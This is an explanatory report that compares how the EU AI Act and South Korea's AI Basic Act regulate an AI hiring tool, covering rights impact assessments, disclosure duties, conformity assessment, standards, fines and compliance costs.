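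### Reusing the data protection assessment

The two assessments share many facts. The original wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, required the rights assessment to "complement" the data protection assessment where the latter already met some of the obligations. The amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026 is more practical because it lets the council copy in the relevant parts or refer to them. This reduces the writing more than the analysis, because if the data protection assessment omitted people with employment gaps, the copied parts will omit them too.

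The AI Office published a draft of the official form on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft, which follows the six items and comes with a notice on who has to do the assessment and when. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. Deployers could also apply until 4 December to try the form on their own systems. Once the form is final, deployers must use it, and an online version will help them fill it in. The duty starts on 2 December 2027.

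Organisations that want to start earlier can use several unofficial guides and templates. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through five phases. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, sets out the elements of a model template. *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page document from the Catalan network of data protection officers DPD en xarxa, combines the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments. The European Data Protection Board also has a draft template for the data protection assessment, as Liebermann (2026) reports in *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*.

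Catalonia's data protection authority has also released free software for rating four indicators of risk for each affected right, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026). Rating each right separately avoids the problems of a single total, but the ratings still need evidence, because a council could rate the risk of discrimination "low" without any testing.

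None of this requires the council to ask applicants what they think. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint that sets out a participatory method, points to a recital suggesting that deployers involve stakeholders, but the article itself does not require it. Asking would still be worthwhile, because a disabled applicant may know of a problem with timed tests that neither A nor the council has considered.

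### Korea's assessment by the seller

Article 35 of the Korean Act requires companies that supply high-impact AI only to "endeavor" to assess its effects on people's rights, and the Ministry cannot enforce this duty. In Park's translation, the assessment should come in advance and must reflect the characteristics of groups that are vulnerable to AI.

The Act relies instead on public purchasing, requiring state agencies to give "priority consideration" to products that have undergone an assessment. This could matter a good deal to vendors that sell mainly to government, but hardly at all to those that sell to private businesses. Because the preference depends on whether a product was assessed and not on the result, the Act, read literally, would favor a tool whose assessment found serious discrimination over a fairer tool that nobody had assessed.

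Park's objection that resellers have to carry out "imaginary assessments" is easier to understand if we imagine B filling in the six European items. B does not know the customer's hiring process, how often the customer will use the tool, who will apply, who will review the scores or how the customer handles complaints. B could say something useful about the risks only by repeating A's test results. Park notes that the United States, like the EU, assigns the assessment to the organisation that uses the AI. A 2025 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to carry out the assessments themselves.

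Assessing earlier has advantages, though. A can still change the design, whereas C can usually only decline to buy the product. One careful assessment by A could also serve hundreds of customers, which is presumably why Article 27 lets deployers rely on a provider's work. It makes sense for A to assess how the tool affects different groups, and for C to add what happens in its own offices.

The Ministry may soon revise its impact assessment guideline, which states that it will be made interoperable with the EU's form once that form is published. But the EU form's questions are addressed to deployers. If the Ministry copies them without changing who has to answer, B will still have to guess at the answers.

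### Telling people that AI is involved

C's exemption from Article 27 does not free it from telling D about the tool. Under Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act, a deployer must inform people when a listed high-risk system makes decisions about them or assists in making them. Because "assists" is enough, C cannot avoid the duty by having a recruiter sign each rejection. A recital adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. C could write in the job advertisement:

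> We use an AI system to score applications for this job. A recruiter sees the score before deciding whom to interview. If we reject you, you can ask us how the system affected our decision.

The article does not specify when C must tell D. Telling her before she applies is much more useful than telling her in the rejection letter, because she could then check that her test certificate is legible or ask for an adjustment for a disability. If the decision will be fully automated, the GDPR already requires C to tell her so when collecting her data.

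Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. If C's employees can apply for the vacancy, C should tell them and their works council before it starts using the tool. Outside applicants like D are not yet workers, so they depend on Article 26(11).

Korea's Article 31(1) requires operators to notify *users* in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI. On the Ministry's reading, A and B must therefore notify C, even though C already knows that it has bought AI. The duty is broader than the European one in one respect, since it covers all generative AI. If A's tool uses a language model to summarise CVs, A must notify C even when a recruiter makes every decision and the tool is not high-impact.

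According to Shin & Kim, an operator can give this notice in its contract or terms of use, on the screen, or on a sign where it provides the service. D could learn that AI is used from a label on the screen of an automated interview, but not from a clause in A's contract with C. Park doubts that such general disclosure satisfies a statute that requires prior notice to users.

The penalties make the mismatch even odder. Once the grace period ends, an operator can be fined for failing to tell C about the AI, but not for never considering the effects on D.

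### What D learns

The table assumes that the EU's high-risk duties have started and that C is a private employer.

| When | In the EU | In Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Before or when D applies | C tells her that AI helps to decide, though the Act sets no exact moment | Nothing under the AI Basic Act. If the decision is fully automated, privacy law requires C to publish its criteria and procedures |
| During an automated interview | A's software tells her that she is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | She learns of it if A put its notice on the screen |
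| After a rejection, if she asks | C explains the AI's role | C explains a fully automated decision under privacy law |
| At any time | Nothing from Article 27. If C were a public authority, she could read a summary in the EU database | A and B publish summaries of their safety measures if the tool is high-impact, but she has to know which tool C used |

If a Korean recruiter signs the rejection, most of the entries in the right-hand column no longer apply. D may then never learn that software ranked her 180th out of 200, so she would not know to ask for an explanation.

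### Whether assessments change decisions

Article 27 has no track record yet, but governments elsewhere have used similar assessments for years, with mixed results.

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal found that the force's data protection and equality assessments for its live face recognition were both inadequate. The force had wrongly assumed that scanning crowds did not infringe anyone's right to privacy. It had also never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, partly because the manufacturer kept its training data secret. The force therefore did not know whether the software was biased, and the Court did not find that it was. British police later commissioned an independent test, which found that the system's fairness depended on the match threshold they chose. Considering possible bias in the original assessment could have led them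 to that test years earlier.

Canada has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment since 2020. The answers to a questionnaire place a system on one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and a human decision-maker. This is an advantage over Article 27, under which no answer triggers further duties. The main weakness of the Canadian assessment is its coverage. In 2024 a register compiled by Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, listed 303 automated tools, nearly all of them federal, while the government's portal held 18 assessments. The government replied that the rule covers only administrative decisions about people, so most of the tools did not need an assessment. That may well be right, but outsiders could not easily check it.

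The outcome was better in Amsterdam. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, describes how the city built a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, found that it wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality, and corrected this. An advisory council that included benefit recipients objected to the whole idea, but the city went ahead with a pilot. On about 1,600 real applications, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women and did no better than caseworkers, and the city dropped it.

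That project went ahead after consultation and a satisfactory test on paper, and stopped only when the pilot's measurements showed that it failed. A council that buys A's tool could run a similar pilot for three months without showing recruiters the scores, and then compare the tool's recommendations with the recruiters' decisions. Article 27 does not require a pilot, and the council may already have signed a three-year contract by the time the authority receives the form.

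Many organisations will also struggle to complete the form. The EU's fundamental rights agency found that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically (FRA, 2025). A good template can remind a council to consider people returning from parental leave, but the council still has to get the error rate for them from A or measure it itself.

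## Proving compliance and what happens without it

Under the EU AI Act, firm A can sell its screening tool without an official's approval. The firm checks the tool itself, signs a statement that it complies, and has to prove this only if an authority asks. A clear way to judge whether a risk is "acceptable" or oversight "appropriate" is therefore important. The EU has asked standards bodies to turn such words into steps that an outsider can check. Korea has a ministerial notice that companies do not strictly have to follow, and Korea's fines are much smaller than the EU's.

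### How a provider checks its own tool

The Act calls the check before sale a conformity assessment. Article 43 lets providers do it alone for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment. A must verify that:

- its quality management system meets Article 17
- the technical file shows that the tool meets the high-risk requirements
- the way A designed the tool, and the way it plans to monitor it, match the file

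The last check is probably the most likely to find a discrepancy. If the file describes a manager signing every test report before a release, but the release records include two versions released without a signed report, A has to correct either its practice or its file.

The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Their providers may assess the systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has designated. Until the Commission has approved the relevant standards, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body.

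AI inside a regulated product is assessed under that product's usual procedure. The Omnibus clarifies that adding AI does not in itself force a manufacturer to use an outside body. If the product's own law lets a manufacturer avoid one by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, but only if it has also applied standards or substitutes that cover all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. A single gap in that coverage, for instance on cybersecurity, would rule this out.

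Testing organisations that already assess medical devices and similar products may assess the AI in them for now. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product duties start.

### The declaration and the public register

After the assessment, A signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the tool's compliance. It adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database.

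Providers that use one of the Article 6(3) exceptions must register too, but the Omnibus removed the requirements to summarise on the registration form why they think the system is not high-risk and to list the countries where it is on sale. A company that sells CV translation software, for example, must still state which exception it relies on but need not give its reasons.

In a recital, the European Union calls this registration crucial for public accountability and says the shorter form does not weaken protection. This is fair where authorities are concerned, because they can still request the provider's full assessment. But a journalist or a rejected applicant will see only a label such as "preparatory task" and cannot judge whether it fits.

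### The state of the European standards

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies comment and vote on each draft in a public "enquiry", usually followed by a formal vote. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the published standard against the Act and cites it in the Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. The presumption of compliance applies only after this citation.

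Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) describe the position in July 2026. The table also includes the later German consultation on human oversight. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

| Subject | Article | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Danish consultation closed on 30 July |
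| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Danish consultation closed on 20 August |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft in preparation in July |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | German consultation closed on 7 October |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the quality management standard the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, which is slightly premature legally. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from around the time of the final vote in June, lists it as not harmonised, and Danish Standards noted in July that harmonisation still required action by the Commission. A provider can organise its work around EN 18286 now, but it gets no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites the standard.

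The delay began because the Commission requested the standards before the AI Act was final. A presentation from the Council of the EU shows that the Commission made the request in May 2023, 14 months before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, and wanted the standards by April 2025. The experts therefore spent the first year writing standards for a law that was still changing. They also had to cover fundamental rights, whereas product standards mostly deal with physical hazards. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were then due to start.

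Agreement was also hard to reach. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the quality management draft failed its enquiry in January 2026 because too few national members supported it and those members represented too small a share of the population. The committee received 1,288 comments on that draft alone.

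CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the drafting. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passes its enquiry, the organisations may skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next edition. Critics say this weakens the principle of consensus, according to the law firm CMS. It also means that A may build its procedures around a first edition that the committee already plans to revise.

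CEN intends to publish the logging standard in May 2027, which would leave about seven months for the Commission and A to share before A's duties start. If a standard is not published, the Commission can write "common specifications", which give the same presumption. A can also use neither and show in its technical file how it met the requirements, but it then has to persuade an authority that its method is good enough.

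### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Some vendors are certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage AI. ETUC reported that CEN and CENELEC were consulting on whether to adopt it as a European standard, but that nobody intended it to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. EN 18286 has that role, particularly for health, safety and fundamental rights.

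Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company decides which parts of its business the management system covers, sets its own objectives and chooses its controls, giving reasons for any it leaves out. The standard requires it to consider effects on individuals and society, but the auditor mainly checks whether the company follows a sound management process. In the earlier example, where A's limit was 80 wrongful rejections among 2,000 qualified applicants, A could hold a valid certificate even if its tool wrongly rejected 110.

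A can still reuse much of the work behind the certificate, such as its procedures for document control, internal audits and training. EN 18286 is similarly limited because it covers only Article 17. To get a presumption that the tool itself conforms, A also needs to follow the other standards, including those on risk, data, logging and oversight.

### Korea's notice, equivalent measures and exemptions

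Because Article 34(2) of the Korean Act only lets the Minister "recommend" the measures in the notice, departing from them is not a breach in itself. European standards are voluntary too, but a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply, and the Korean Act creates no such presumption for the notice. Following the notice is still the safest course, because the Ministry would find it awkward to punish a company for doing what the Ministry had recommended.

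Article 34(3) treats a company as compliant if it has taken equivalent measures under another law, in the cases the Enforcement Decree sets out. The decree's exemptions for self-driving cars and the other sectors mentioned earlier are based on this provision. The Act does not apply to AI used solely for national defence or security, and the EU has a similar exclusion. None of this helps A, because no Korean regulator has comparable safety rules for hiring software.

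Korea has no compulsory conformity assessment. Under Article 30, operators of high-impact AI should "endeavor" to have it verified or certified beforehand, and state agencies must give certified products priority consideration. Park reports that the trade association BSA asked the Ministry in 2025 not to make outside certification compulsory.

Park would rely on international industry standards for flexibility, not on vague legal duties. That would let A use one set of documents in Seoul and Brussels, although the Ministry would learn little from a management standard alone about how the tool treats D. Choi Kyoung-jin, head of the Korean Association for AI and Law, told 이 and 남 that the government might also draw on the EU's detailed criteria when it amends the rules on high-impact AI.

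### What a breach can cost

For breaches of the high-risk duties, the EU ceiling is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose A's turnover is €2 billion:

0.03 × €2 billion = €60 million

The calculation uses the whole company's turnover, even if hiring software is a small part of its business. Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (about €17,000), regardless of company size. A would take in €17,000 in about four and a half minutes and €60 million in 11 days.

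| Breach | EU ceiling at €2 billion turnover | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| No risk management, records or human oversight | €60 million | Order first, then up to 30 million won for ignoring it |
| No risk assessment of a frontier model | €60 million | Order first, then up to 30 million won for ignoring it |
| No notice that AI is in use | €60 million | Up to 30 million won directly |
| No assessment of effects on rights, where the law calls for one | Depends on national law | No fine |

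The maximum fines under the two laws are much closer for small companies. A small or medium-sized company in the EU faces the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could pay at most €30,000. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, so one with a turnover of €150 million now faces a maximum of €4.5 million instead of €15 million.

These are maximums, and authorities setting a fine must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how many people it affected. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a city council that uses A's tool carelessly might not be fined.

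Korea fines two breaches directly: failing to tell users that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and failing to appoint a domestic representative. According to the International Trade Administration, a foreign company without a Korean office needs a representative if, for example, its revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million). With revenue of €2 billion, A would exceed that threshold.

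If a company breaches any duty in Article 34, the frontier duties in Article 32 or the duty to label AI-generated content, the Ministry must first investigate, find the breach and order the company to stop or correct it. It can fine the company only if the company ignores the order.

The EU's AI Office has a stronger way to enforce its orders against the companies it supervises, such as those that build a system on their own group's general-purpose model. Besides fines, it can impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, on the most natural reading of a clumsy sentence in the Omnibus. For A that would be:

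0.05 × €2 billion / 365 ≈ €274,000 a day

The AI Office can also fine these companies for breaches not covered by the Act's general list of fines. That list does not mention the fundamental rights impact assessment or D's right to an explanation, so the penalty for most deployers depends on national law. The Omnibus added to the list the duty of suppliers to help the provider of a high-risk system. If M, which trained the model inside A's tool, refuses to give A the information it needs, M now risks a fine.

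### Enforcement so far

Neither the EU nor South Korea is publicly known to have fined anyone for breaching the high-risk or high-impact duties. The EU cannot yet impose such fines because its high-risk duties have not started. The EU's AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but it has announced little about how it uses its powers.

In Korea, the Ministry is still holding back investigations and fines except after serious harm. It has mainly advised companies on their duties. The International Trade Administration describes a help desk, run through the Korea Software Industry Association, that answers their questions.

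Once the European duties start, authorities will probably learn of many problems from complaints, which D can file with the market surveillance authority. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body that suspects discrimination can also obtain A's file through that authority, which must demand the documents from A if it does not have them. This spares the equality body a dispute with A's lawyers, but an understaffed authority could take months to pass the documents on.

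### Costs and the burden on small firms

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, before the Act was final. The Commission's impact assessment put the cost of meeting the high-risk requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, and the organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

Those figures do not include a quality management system. A supporting study by Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Over five years:

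€193,000 + 5 × €71,400 = €550,000

€330,000 + 5 × €71,400 = €687,000

This is 11% to 14% of revenue for a vendor that sells €1 million of software a year, and about 0.2% to 0.3% for one that sells €50 million.

Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used such figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). He argued that a small company with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. Renda and two colleagues replied that most of this was the cost of a new quality management system, and that many companies already have such a system in some form.

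Both sides are partly right, because a medical device maker has had to run such a system for years, while a start-up that sells hiring software may well have none.

The Commission's estimate for oversight looks low for a tool like A's. Under the staffing plan described earlier, employer C's recruiters spend 500 hours a year reviewing 10,000 applications. At €40 an hour, that comes to €2 per application and €20,000 a year, two and a half times the Commission's upper figure. That figure is an average over all high-risk systems, so it is a poor guide to the cost of overseeing one that assesses thousands of people.

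The EU gives small firms the lighter paperwork described earlier and lower maximum fines. These measures help, but small firms still bear the fixed cost of working out what the law requires. Late standards added to the burden, so finished standards and good templates might save a small vendor more than another exemption would, without reducing D's protection.

Korean start-ups have complained about the burden too, and Park adds that many were unaware of their duties or unprepared for them. In a late 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups by the industry group Startup Alliance, only about 2% had a compliance plan. The fine is at most 30 million won and usually follows an order to comply, so the start-ups' expense is mostly lawyers and staff time. Clearer rules on who counts as an operator would reduce that expense.

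### Standards bodies and questions of rights

According to ETUC, the risk management draft includes methods for deciding whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk. For a hiring tool, setting those methods comes close to deciding how many qualified people a vendor may wrongly reject, and how unequally those rejections may be distributed. Critics object that a private committee should not make that decision.

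The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory took this objection to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group complained that the Commission had not made CEN and CENELEC publish the committee's membership, members' interests or meeting minutes, and that large technology companies dominated the work. By the group's own count in 2025, 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

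In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission that these issues were significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, cites a 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The Court did not decide whether the public may also see the agendas and minutes.

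The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of each standard before approving it, and is working to involve more civil society groups. It also suggested ways to make the process more transparent.

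This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody supervises the committee, though it is less convincing for limits on harm to rights. The Commission can easily check whether a logging standard covers the three purposes in Article 12. But the Act gives no figure or test for "acceptable" risk, so the Commission has little to compare the committee's choice with. If a standard allowed a 5-point gap between two groups' wrongful rejection rates, the Commission would have to judge for itself whether that gap was morally acceptable.

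Equality law would still apply whatever a standard allowed. Without standards, the decision would not necessarily be more democratic, because each vendor would set its own limit in private. The committee could let providers set the limits and require them to publish those limits with reasons. Publishing the committee's minutes would also help, because outsiders could see who had argued for a lenient rule.

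### The case against Korea's sanctions

Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea* that Korean civic groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" when the Ministry published its draft decree in November 2025. They objected to the delayed fines, among other things. Meanwhile, industry groups said the rules would make Korean AI less competitive.

Because regulators must issue an order before they can impose a fine, a company that considers only its costs has little reason to comply early. It could skip the risk management plan, wait for an inspector, and comply when the order arrives, saving money in the meantime without being fined. If a proper plan costs more than the €17,000 fine, even ignoring the order might be cheaper than complying.

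The Ministry defends its approach by citing its principle of "minimum necessary regulation". There is a good argument for orders while the law is new and its meaning is unclear. If A misread an ambiguous guideline, a chance to correct the mistake is fairer than an immediate fine. A could also lose customers after a public order, because few employers want to be seen using a hiring tool that the government has found deficient.

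Companies can face much larger fines under other Korean laws. In August 2025 the privacy regulator fined the mobile operator SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won, nearly 4,500 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act, after a leak of customer data. But privacy law would not punish A for having no risk management plan, so it fills only part of the gap.

None of these arguments justifies the same maximum fine for a start-up and a company with a turnover of €2 billion. The Assembly could keep the order-first procedure and tie the fine for ignoring an order to the company's turnover.

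Larger fines would not help people whom South Korea's Act leaves out. Lee describes a dispute over robot dogs that Hyundai Steel deployed to patrol its Dangjin plant. Critics saw them as a way to watch workers. The system probably does not count as high-impact AI, so the company would have no high-impact duties to breach. The EU's high-risk list includes AI that monitors workers' performance or behaviour.
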